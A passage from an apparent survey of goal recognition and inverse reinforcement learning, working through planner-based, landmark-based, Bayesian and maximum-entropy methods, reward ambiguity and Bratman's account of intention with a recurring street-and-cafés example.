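Later work reduced the number of slow planner calls. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) found that for path-planning a simpler formula gives the same result in less than half the time, under all but one set of conditions. The formula replaces c(*G*, not *O*) with c(*G*), which the observer can compute before seeing anything. The exception is when every optimal plan contains the observations, as with the goal directly above the actor.

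### Actors who don't know where things are

A person searching for keys may open the same drawer twice. To an observer who assumes that the person knows where the keys are, the second look is wasted effort. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), Ramírez and Geffner extended their approach to actors with incomplete information. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the actor cannot see the state directly, so it has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after each look.

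In their example, an actor wants item A, item B or both, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. Item B is in drawer 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. When the actor searches a drawer that contains a wanted item, they have a one in five chance of overlooking it. The observer sees the actor open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Drawer 1 is a poor place to start looking for B, and going back to it makes sense for someone who may have overlooked A. The posterior probabilities are 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both.

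To compute them, a planner first works out the expected cost of reaching each goal from each belief. The observer then simulates many actors with that goal, who choose actions in a Boltzmann-rational way, and counts how many of the simulated runs contain the observed actions:

P(*O* | *G*) ≈ runs that contain *O* / all runs.

This version counts every route that a simulated actor takes, so the optimal plan no longer represents all the others. Ramírez and Geffner tested it with 10,000 runs per goal. When the observer saw 30 per cent of the actions, the true goal ranked first in 77 per cent of the drawer problems and 73 per cent of the problems about a cook making one of five dishes. When the observer saw 70 per cent, the figures rose to 93 and 95 per cent. In a third set, about fetching coffee or printing an article in an office, the true goal always ranked first.

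The observer still has to know what the actor believes at the start. Ramírez and Geffner note that an observer who doesn't know this could list several possible starting beliefs and infer which one the actor holds together with the goal.

### Counting unavoidable steps

Other researchers avoided calling a planner for each new set of observations. A *landmark* is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include. The observer works out the landmarks of each goal in advance, and recognition then requires little more than counting. In the simplest version, the score of a goal is

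number of its landmarks observed so far / total number of its landmarks.

*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) refines this by first discarding goals whose scores fall too far below the best one, then averaging the scores over the separate facts that make up each remaining goal. On Blocks World problems with 10% of the actions observed, the method took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for Ramírez and Geffner's approach.

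Accuracy depended heavily on how far below the best score a goal could fall and still be returned. The method found the true goal in 36 per cent of these problems with no margin and in 89 per cent with a margin of 30 per cent. Ramírez and Geffner's approach found it in 84 per cent. A wider margin lets the method return more goals, and Pereira and Meneguzzi do not list how many it returned at each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain reflects better recognition.

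The scores also aren't probabilities. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) notes that these heuristics make no use of priors. A score never goes down either, because a landmark still counts after the actor turns back. Suppose a walker sets out from cell 5 towards café A, turns round in cell 2 and heads for B. Each café has five landmarks, the five steps that lead to it. The walker has passed three of A's, so A stays ahead until the walker has also passed three of B's, at cell 8. The cost-difference method begins to favour B as soon as the walker passes cell 5 on the way back, because B is then the nearer café.

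### Actors who waste effort

If someone wanders in a way that suits no goal, an observer should become less sure where they are going. But Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, proved that the 2010 formula raises the probability of the leading goal when the wasted effort adds the same amount to the cost of reaching every goal.

For example, let Δ be 0 for one goal and 2 for another, with β = 1 and equal priors. The likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.12, and the first goal has a probability of 0.81. If the actor wastes ten more steps, the differences become 10 and 12. Both likelihoods are then tiny, but the probability of the first goal rises to 0.88. The 1 in 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)) causes this rise, because it reduces the ratio between the likelihoods when the differences are small but has little effect when they are large.

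Masters and Sardina also traced a zigzag path among three goals. With β = 1, the formula gave a probability of 0.97 to the first goal, then 0.98 to the third, and later more than 0.99 to the first again. A robot that acted on these figures would have switched from one nearly certain prediction to another within a few steps.

Their remedy has two parts. They drop the 1, so that P(*O* | *G*) is proportional to exp(−βΔ), and they let β depend on how efficient the actor has been:

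β = (the largest value, over all goals, of c(*G*) / c(*G*, *O*))^γ.

If the actor is on an optimal path to some goal, β is 1. It falls towards 0 as the path becomes wasteful for every goal, and the constant γ controls how fast it falls. With γ = 2, the three probabilities on the zigzag become 0.98, 0.63 and 0.60. The goals rank in the same order as in the 2010 method.

People don't seem to rely on efficiency as much as any of these formulas do. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes experiments by Berkovitz in which observers often recognised a goal quickly and correctly from motion that was far from optimal, and took longer when the motion was optimal.

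Seemingly irrational behaviour can also mean that the actor has changed goals. Masters and Sardina's example of irrational behaviour is a cook who gets out a frying pan, peels potatoes and opens a can of soup, as if pursuing fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup in turn. By their definition, the cook is irrational whatever the real goal is, and so is the walker who turned round in cell 2. When the walker reaches cell 8, after six steps straight towards B, the best available ratio is 5/11, so β is about 0.21 when γ = 2. With equal priors, the probability of B is then 0.78, whereas the 2010 formula with β = 1 puts it above 0.99. The lower probability is more appropriate for a drunk or deceptive walker than for one who has only changed goals.

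### Two studies from 2026

Most of these comparisons use the problems that Ramírez and Geffner published, or sets derived from them, in which planners generated the behaviour. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, argue that this makes the tests too easy, because a given planner tends to reach a goal in its own way, while real actors reach it in different ways.

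One experiment used a planner that returns several plans to generate five plans for each goal, and tested a landmark-based recogniser on all of them. It varied how many of the five plans the recogniser had to get right for the goal to count as recognised. With a tenth of the actions observed, the recogniser's average precision (the share of its selected goals that were true) was 57 per cent when one success in five was enough and 13 per cent when all five were required. With half the actions observed, it was 90 and 54 per cent respectively, and with all the actions observed, 95 and 93 per cent.

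The drop shows that success on one plan is weak evidence of success on another, at least when there are few observations. The drop alone doesn't measure planner bias, because five successes are harder than one. A recogniser that was right half the time, independently for each plan, would be right on all five only 3 per cent of the time. On a more lenient measure that also gives credit for each wrong goal rejected, the recogniser scored between 76 and 89 per cent with a tenth of the actions, depending on how many successes it needed. It scored 85 per cent on the old test set.

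The other study, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models can recognise goals without a planner. Four language models received the domain model, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions as text, with no worked examples. They were OpenAI's commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and two smaller models with downloadable weights. Each had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and then explain its reasoning. The four problem domains were Blocks World, a campus, parcel delivery by truck, and robots moving containers at a dock.

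In the table, accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the recogniser's answer included the true goal. Precision gives less credit for answers with more goals, so a correct answer with four goals counts as a quarter.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
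| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B appears to beat the landmark method early on, but it returned an average of 4.9 goals, compared with the landmark method's 1.3. Given the whole plan, it was slightly less accurate and more precise. GPT-4o improved little when given ten times as much evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal in the list. Qwen often returned nothing.

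The prompt may have caused some of these failures. It required the scores before the reasoning, so the models could not use their written explanations to reach an answer. It also didn't mention that some actions might be missing from the observed sequence. A sequence with gaps can look impossible, because some actions occur before their preconditions are met. Qwen sometimes refused to answer for this reason, and GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same score. Gusmão and colleagues propose putting the reasoning first in the next experiment. Until someone runs that experiment, the results show how these four models respond to one demanding prompt and are a poor guide to what later models can do.

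### One goal from start to finish

All the planner-based methods described here compare the whole sequence of observations with one goal at a time. *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered's 2021 survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, identifies an implicit assumption that the actor's goal never changes. All the planning-based recognisers in its comparison make this assumption. Only the models of Baker and colleagues, among those it reviews, explicitly handle changing goals, and the survey lists actors who change their minds as a subject for future research.

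Some later work uses "dynamic" in a different sense. *ODGR* (2024), short for online dynamic goal recognition, calls a goal dynamic if it was not on the recogniser's list before inference began. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) likewise aims for recognisers that adapt quickly when the recognition task changes. Such a recogniser can still assume that the actor has a single goal throughout each episode.

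The assumption also appears in probabilistic models that update at every step. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, study an observer who chooses where to look in order to identify the goal sooner. The observer keeps a joint probability distribution over the actor's position and goal. At each step, the model moves the actor to a new position and leaves the goal unchanged.

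On the street, the assumption matters as soon as the gust comes. After seeing one step left, the observer gives A a probability of 0.78. The wind then pushes the walker to cell 6, and the observer has to restart the planning problem there and choose a prior. If the observer carries over 0.78, the next step left raises it to 0.97, which is correct if the walker still has the same goal. If the observer goes back to the original 0.3, the same step raises it only to 0.78, which is correct if the walker chose a goal afresh in cell 6. The method gives no reason to prefer either prior, because it does not include a probability that a gust would make the walker reconsider. It also has no variable for when the walker settled on A or what would make them give it up.

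## Inferring rewards, and how a goal becomes a reward

An observer with a planner knows the cost of each step and only has to infer where the walker is going. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the costs and rewards are unknown, and inferring them requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. IRL's founding papers differ mainly in this assumption.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

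Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent always takes an optimal action. In the simplest case, the observer knows the agent's whole policy and looks for the reward functions that would make that policy optimal.

Suppose that rewards belong to states, so that R(*s*) is what the agent collects at each time step it spends in *s*. The agent collects this whatever it does next, so two actions differ only in the value of the states they lead to. The policy is optimal if, in every state *s*, its action *a*\* leads to states at least as valuable on average as any other action *a* would:

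Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*\*) V(*s*′) ≥ Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′).

The values depend on the rewards through V = R + γT\*V. Here V and R are lists with one entry per state, and T\* is the table of transition probabilities under the policy. Solving for V gives V = (I − γT\*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the inequality gives Ng and Russell's condition, which Ruiz-Serra and Harré reproduce in essentially this form:

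(T\* − Tₐ)(I − γT\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action *a*.

The observer knows everything in this expression except R, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy.

On the street with two cafés, suppose that the policy is to step left in every cell, and that a walker who steps left in cell 0 or right in cell 10 stays put. Let γ be 0.9, and let only the cafés have rewards, *r*_A and *r*_B per time step. The tightest inequality comes from cell 10, where the walker could stay in café B but leaves for A, ten steps away. It works out to

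*r*_B ≤ 0.9⁹ × *r*_A ≈ 0.39 *r*_A,

and *r*_A must not be negative. B may therefore be worth a third as much as A, or nothing, or it may be a place the walker hates. Setting both rewards to zero also satisfies the condition.

To choose among these possibilities, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that are small and under which any other action would be clearly worse. They maximise

Σ (loss from the next-best action in *s*) − λ Σ |R(*s*)|,

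where both sums run over all states and no reward may exceed a fixed size. The observer chooses λ, the penalty on large rewards. On the street, the first sum comes to about 13*r*_A − 2*r*_B. If λ is below 2, the observer gives B the lowest reward allowed, as if the walker were fleeing from it. If λ is between 2 and 13, only A has a reward, and if λ is above 13, every reward is zero. The walker's behaviour is the same in all three cases.

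### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not pick a single answer. They start from a prior over reward functions and update it after each action, using the Boltzmann-rational model of choice. For actions *a*₁, *a*₂, … in states *s*₁, *s*₂, …, this gives

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(β Q\*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ; R)) / Zᵢ.

Π means the observer multiplies one factor per action. Q\* is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities of the available actions in *s*ᵢ add up to 1.

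Ramachandran and Amir can multiply the factors in this way because they explicitly assume that the agent's policy is stationary. A stationary policy stays the same over time and doesn't depend on what the agent did or saw earlier.

For example, in the walk from the first section, the walker steps left in cell 5, a gust pushes them to cell 6, and they step left again. Let *d* be the number of extra steps the walker would take to reach A instead of B. Suppose β = 1, each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Suppose also that the observer considers only three values of *d*, all equally likely beforehand.

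| Preference for A (*d*) | Chance of left in cell 5 | Chance of left in cell 6 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.608 |

The observer concludes that the walker probably prefers A strongly. Most of the evidence against *d* = 0 comes from the step after the gust. A walker who had merely settled on A would also take that step, but the observer assumes a stationary policy, which excludes this explanation.

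The prior can express what the observer expects about the rewards. If most states probably have little or no reward, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero. They prove that with this prior and a complete optimal policy, the most probable reward function is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns, so the penalty λ in that algorithm expresses a prior belief about rewards. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the scale, because a few states (the goals) have high rewards and the rest have very low ones.

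The observer usually can't compute the posterior exactly, because rewards form a continuum. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples by moving from one reward function to a neighbouring one, which usually changes the best policy only slightly. They also prove that an observer who must act on the agent's behalf loses least, on average, by following the best policy for the mean of the posterior. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the agents had either not finished learning or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered their rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

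### Probabilities over whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions. They describe each route by its features, such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns. If *f* lists these quantities and θ lists the reward for one unit of each, then in a world without chance

P(route | θ) = exp(θ · *f*(route)) / Z(θ),

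where θ · *f* is the route's total reward and Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible routes.

Ziebart and colleagues derive this formula by requiring that the model's routes contain, on average, as much of each feature as the routes people actually took. Many distributions over routes meet this requirement, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, which favours no route more than the requirement makes necessary. To fit the weights, the observer raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the real routes than in the model's, lowers the weight of any that is less common, and repeats until the two match. When outcomes depend on chance, as in the windy street, they use an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

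Choosing between routes differs from choosing between actions even when everyone's preferences are the same. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work. One leaves home by its own road, while the other two share a road and then fork. A commuter who chooses action by action takes each road out of home half the time, so the three routes have probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-by-action model, a route can lose probability just because it passes more junctions, and the same route can have a different probability on the return trip.

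Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from each trip's start and destination.

| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
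|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Action-by-action model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning the drivers' preferences helped much more than the switch from actions to routes did.

### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward explains any behaviour under Ng and Russell's condition. The Boltzmann model removes this particular problem, because a walker with zero rewards would choose left or right with equal probability at each step, and would take five steps left in a row only once in 32 attempts on average.

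Reward shaping causes a more stubborn ambiguity. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed that this change leaves the optimal policies unchanged, a result that the lecture notes *Inverse RL* present. The added terms cancel along a route because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. The Boltzmann model doesn't distinguish the changed reward from the original either, because shaping lowers the value of every action in *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the actions' relative probabilities stay the same.

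On the street, let Φ be the distance to the nearer café, and let γ be 1. Before shaping, every step costs 1. After shaping, a step towards the nearer café costs 2 and a step towards the middle costs 0. From cell 6, the cost of reaching A rises from 6 to 10 and the cost of reaching B rises from 4 to 8. The difference is still 2, so the walker behaves as before.

The original and shaped rewards can predict different behavior once the street changes. Suppose an equally good café opens in cell 5 and the walker is in cell 1. Under the original reward, going to A has a cost of 1 and going to the new café has a cost of 4, so the walker should go to A. Under the shaped reward, the costs are 2 for A and 0 for the new café, so the walker should go to the new café. An observer who had watched the old street for years would have no evidence about which prediction was right.

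More varied observations can help an observer infer an agent's reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents who choose with some randomness, and characterise all the reward functions that lead to a given policy in a given environment. They show that an observer can determine the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In practice, the observer must be sure that the reward stayed the same.

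### Preferences or irrationality

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Even within the Boltzmann model, someone with β = 2 behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 whose rewards are twice as large, so an observer can't tell whether a person is choosing more carefully or cares more about the outcome.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalise this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They write an agent's policy as

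π = *p*(R),

where *p* is a planner, meaning any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, rational or not. The observer sees π and wants to recover R without knowing *p*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

For a walker who always steps left, at least three pairs fit perfectly:

- The walker wants to be in A and plans well.
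- The walker wants to stay away from A and always picks the worst action for that purpose.
- The walker wants nothing and follows the rule "step left".

More walks on the street won't separate these explanations, because all three predict the same steps.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, doesn't work either. They prove that some absurd pairs, such as a perfectly rational agent who wants to do exactly what it does, are always almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. They also argue that an accurate account of a person's preferences and biases is likely to be much more complex, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd pairs. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people value, or about what counts as a mistake, that can't be learned from behaviour alone.

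The theorem allows every conceivable planner, so it doesn't show that modest assumptions about the planner fail. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that taxi drivers trade off things like time and fuel fairly efficiently, and this assumption improved their predictions. But good predictions don't confirm the inferred rewards, since a wrong pair of reward and planner can predict equally well. On the windy street, equal preferences combined with a planner that sticks to its first choice fit the walk as well as a preference for A does.

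### A goal written as a reward

The model of a walker with a single goal already expresses that goal as a reward of −1 for each step until the walker arrives and 0 from then on.

With this translation, the inverse planning of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) is a restricted form of Bayesian IRL. It uses the same Boltzmann likelihood and Bayes' rule, but its prior allows only a short list of reward functions, one for each goal. (Some of their models also let the goal change or include a subgoal.) Fixing the cost of a step removes the ambiguity from reward shaping, because it keeps the shaped versions of each reward off the list.

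An observer restricted to the two goals can't represent a walker who slightly prefers A, or one who likes both cafés equally. The table of preferences above shows that in cells 5 and 6, a walker whose goal is A has the same chance of stepping left, 0.88, as a walker with *d* = 4. A goal therefore acts like a preference strong enough to outweigh the distances involved.

A goal can be written as a reward in more than one way. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a goal as a single state with a positive reward. If steps carry no penalty, discounting still makes it better to arrive sooner. This version and one with a penalty for each step both favour the shortest route, but they give different probabilities of a wrong step. With a penalty of 1 per step and β = 1, a walker heading for A steps left with probability 0.88 wherever they are between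 the cafés. With a reward of 10 at A and γ = 0.9 instead, the probability is 0.75 in cell 5 and 0.85 in cell 1, because a detour loses more of the discounted reward when the walker is closer to A.

Some goals need a richer description of the state. If the walker wants to visit A and then B, a reward for being in cell 10 is not enough. The state has to record whether the walker has already been to A.

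### Three calculations for one step

The translation also connects maximum-entropy IRL to the planner method of Ramírez and Geffner. In a deterministic world where the only reward is the negative cost of each action, the maximum-entropy formula for a plan π that reaches goal *G* becomes

P(π | *G*) = exp(−β c(π)) / Σ exp(−β c(π′)),

where the sum runs over all plans π′ for *G*. The probability that the plan contains the observations *O* is then

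P(*O* | *G*) = *W*(*O*) / (*W*(*O*) + *W*(not *O*)),

where *W*(*O*) is the sum of exp(−β c(π)) over all plans for *G* that contain the observations and *W*(not *O*) is the same sum over those that do not. If the observer keeps only the cheapest plan in each sum, this becomes

exp(−β c(*G*, *O*)) / (exp(−β c(*G*, *O*)) + exp(−β c(*G*, not *O*))) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)),

which is the cost-difference formula. The planner method is thus maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed list of goals, known costs and one plan standing in for many.

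To see how much the shortcut matters in the street example, suppose the walker has taken one step left from cell 5, β is 1, and A and B are equally likely beforehand.

| Method | Likelihood if the goal is A | Likelihood if the goal is B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, cheapest plans only | 1 | 0.119 | 0.894 |
| Maximum entropy, all plans | 1 | 0.192 | 0.839 |
| Boltzmann choice of a single action | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

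The first row is the earlier planner calculation with equal priors. The full sum gives the step left the same likelihood under A, because every route to A includes it. The step becomes more likely under B, because the sum also counts wandering routes to B, including seven nine-step plans that contain the step. The observer is therefore less sure that the walker is heading for A.

The Boltzmann calculation gives the probability that the walker's *first* action is a step left. A walker heading for A might step right first, so the likelihood under A is below 1. Chandra and colleagues use the same one-step formula and get the distances from a planner.

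These differences are small, but the full sum can fail. Longer plans are less probable but far more numerous, so if β is below about 0.65 on this street, their total weight is infinite and the formula gives no answer. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can happen even when every step has a cost.

Adding up all the plans one by one is usually impractical. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the destination and combining routes that pass through the same state. Chandra and colleagues instead estimate a similar sum by sampling. Their observer sees only where someone is at a single moment and must consider both how the person got there and where they might go next. By sampling only paths that pass through the observed position, they needed 10 samples per goal for a problem on which earlier researchers had used over 300,000.

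### What each observer needs, and what carries over

Although the formulas are closely related, the two traditions give the observer different information.

| | Goal recognition | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied in advance | Candidate goals, and a model of how someone would pursue each | States, actions and usually transition probabilities |
| Observed | Part of one episode | Usually many complete episodes |
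| Inferred | One goal, or a probability for each | A reward function, or a distribution over reward functions |
| Main use | Predicting or helping with the present episode | Predicting or imitating behaviour in new episodes |

Elhadad and colleagues draw the contrast differently, treating goal recognition as a problem and IRL as a way of learning that may help solve it.

A taxi driver's reward depends on the destination and on the costs of the roads. Ziebart and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the costs from trips with known destinations, whereas goal recognition usually takes the costs as given and infers the destination. They assumed that road costs are the same whatever the destination, so they could learn one set of weights from thousands of trips to different places. They also proposed using the learned weights to infer an unknown destination from the first part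 of a journey, which is goal recognition with learned costs.

A reward function is useful in new situations because the observer can compute a new policy from it. If a bridge closes, an observer who knows how much drivers dislike left turns and slow roads can still predict their detours. A record of past routes would help less. Ramachandran and Amir give this as a reason to infer rewards. However, a reward that fits the old situation perfectly can still fail in the new one, as the café in cell 5 shows.

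A planner-based recogniser can also cope with a closed bridge if someone updates the domain model, and it can consider a new goal as soon as someone adds it to the list. Recognisers that learn a separate policy for each goal are less flexible. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which new sets of goals arrive after the initial training. The paper lists four of the benchmark's six learned recognisers as able to adapt to new goals in practice.

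### Learning a policy for each goal

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) presents one of the two methods that can't adapt. The method avoids the need to write a domain model by hand or run a planner during recognition. For each candidate goal, it sets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, then runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for 500 episodes to learn a table of Q-values. To recognise a goal, the observer compares the observed actions with each table and picks the goal whose table matches best.

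Amado and colleagues used a test set of 210 problems, each with four candidate goals chosen to be hard to tell apart. The table compares Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method with the measure of theirs that was most accurate on clean observations. That measure turns Q-values into action probabilities. The table shows F-scores, which reach 1 only if a recogniser always returns the true goal and nothing else. In the noisy problems, the actor takes two wrong steps and has to recover.

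| Domain | 10% of actions: learned | 10%: planner | 50%, noisy: learned | 50%, noisy: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Grid navigation | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With few observations, the planner method almost always included the true goal but often returned others as well, while the learned recogniser tended to return fewer goals. Under noise, the learned recogniser did worse than the planner in two of the three domains. A second measure, which adds up the Q-values of the observed actions, scored 0.90, 0.95 and 0.50 on the same noisy problems. The advantage under noise that Amado and colleagues report for their approach therefore depends on the measure and the domain, and each figure comes from only ten problems.

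Amado and colleagues say that a goal recogniser does not need to infer the actor's rewards. This is reasonable when the only task is to pick a goal from a list. They stipulate rewards that produce useful Q-values, without using any observations of the actor to set them. Such a recogniser can identify A as the walker's goal, but it cannot estimate how much the walker likes A.

### Learning what actions cost

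In *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024) assume that each actor's goal and the effects of every action are known, and look for action costs that would make the observed plans optimal. This is Ng and Russell's question posed in terms of classical planning.

Sometimes no such costs exist. Suppose that one driver travels from town X to town Y by way of Z, and another travels from X to Z by way of Y, although direct roads are available. If both routes are optimal, then

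c(XZ) + c(ZY) ≤ c(XY) and c(XY) + c(YZ) ≤ c(XZ).

Adding the two inequalities gives c(ZY) + c(YZ) ≤ 0. This is impossible, because Morales and colleagues require every action to cost at least 1. The same requirement rules out the zero-reward solution.

Their algorithm therefore makes as many of the plans optimal as it can, then picks the solution with the lowest total cost. It compares each observed plan with up to *k* alternatives that a planner generates. With ten plans to explain and 1,000 alternatives per plan, it made 81 per cent of the plans optimal in a grid domain and all of them in a cocktail-mixing domain, compared with 27 and 17 per cent when every cost was set to 1. With 1,000 plans to explain, both approaches made 37 per cent optimal in the grid domain, while in the cocktail domain the algorithm made 8 per cent optimal and setting every cost to 1 made 6 per cent optimal.

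Some of this decline is due to how the test was designed. For each problem, Morales and colleagues generated 100 different plans and sampled from them, so many of the plans conflicted or contained unnecessary actions. Requiring exact optimality is strict for such data, and a Boltzmann model would have allowed for imperfect plans. They leave slightly suboptimal plans to future work. They also distinguish their problem from IRL because most IRL methods assume one reward function and thus one goal. The taxi study is an exception, since its model learned shared costs from trips with different destinations.

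### Learning from the people whose goals matter

Elhadad and colleagues designed the 2026 recogniser GRAIL for people with habits, such as the walker who always goes to the grocery through the park. It learns one policy for each goal from demonstrations by the actors themselves. Given a new partial walk, it scores each goal by how closely its policy's actions match the observed ones.

They tried three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated action in each state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second program can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) works similarly but also infers a reward function. The main tests used a nine-by-nine grid, with seven demonstrations per goal for training and three for testing. They used Amado and colleagues' method as the baseline.

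When there were two candidate goals and the actors always preferred one of several equally short routes, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20 to 40 per cent of the walk, while the baseline's F-score was between 0.3 and 0.5. The next table shows F-scores for the hardest grid problems, which had six candidate goals. The inefficient actors turned left and right on the spot before every move.

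| Actor and share observed | Baseline | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Inefficient, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

GRAIL's advantage is largest when the actors have a consistent quirk that also appears in the demonstrations. It was designed for this case, but the experimenters programmed the quirks and used the same ones in training and testing, and people's habits are less regular. GRAIL also needs labeled demonstrations of every candidate goal, which an observer on an ordinary street would not have.

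The results give little reason to infer rewards if recognition is the only aim. On the grid, AIRL scored slightly below GAIL in all 18 combinations of actor, number of goals and share observed, although the differences were usually smaller than the variation between runs. GRAIL doesn't use the inferred reward during recognition, only the policy that AIRL learns with it. A reward might have been more useful if the map had changed between training and testing, but Elhadad and colleagues kept the environment fixed.

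## What it means to be committed to a plan

Planner-based recognisers assume the walker has one goal throughout, and Bayesian IRL explains the whole walk with one reward function. Neither model represents when the walker settled on café A or what would make them reconsider. To add these, an observer needs a more exact idea of what settling on a plan involves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. For example, a walker may intend at breakfast to go to A, later step left with the intention of reaching A, and take each step intentionally. Commitment mainly concerns intentions for the future, because these have to last until it is time to act.

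A person intends to do something if they have decided to do it, will act on that decision when the time comes unless they reconsider, and meanwhile treat the decision as fixed when making other plans. A desire differs from an intention because it leaves open whether to act.

An intention also differs from a prediction. The walker may expect to get wet on the way to A without intending to, so if the rain stops, they won't look for another way to get wet. Intentions differ from habits too. Someone may turn left every morning without having decided anything. If roadworks block the pavement, the habit won't help them find another route, but someone who intends to reach A will look for one.

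### Bratman's account

This definition follows Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). According to *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), Bratman held that desires merely have the potential to influence what people do, while intentions control it. ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention.) Intentions also have inertia, meaning they resist reconsideration, and people use them as starting points for further planning.

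Suppose a lecturer intends to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow. The lecturer has to find a way to get there, but after deciding to drive, no longer has a reason to look up trains. The intention also rules out a meeting in Paris at the same hour. The lecturer may want to do both, but cannot rationally intend both while believing that doing both is impossible.

This filter allows some options that conflict with what the lecturer believes. The lecturer may believe they will leave at ten and then consider leaving at eight to pick up a colleague. That option is admissible because deciding to leave at eight would change the belief. The filter does exclude an option that would require being in Amsterdam and Paris at once, since no decision could make that possible.

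Bratman argued that people need plans because they lack the time to work out the best action at every moment, and because they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. A plan can serve both purposes while it is still incomplete. Someone who decides in autumn to visit Paris next spring can leave the dates, the train and the hotel for later, but the decision already gives them a reason to keep some of the spring free.

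### The donkey and the mast

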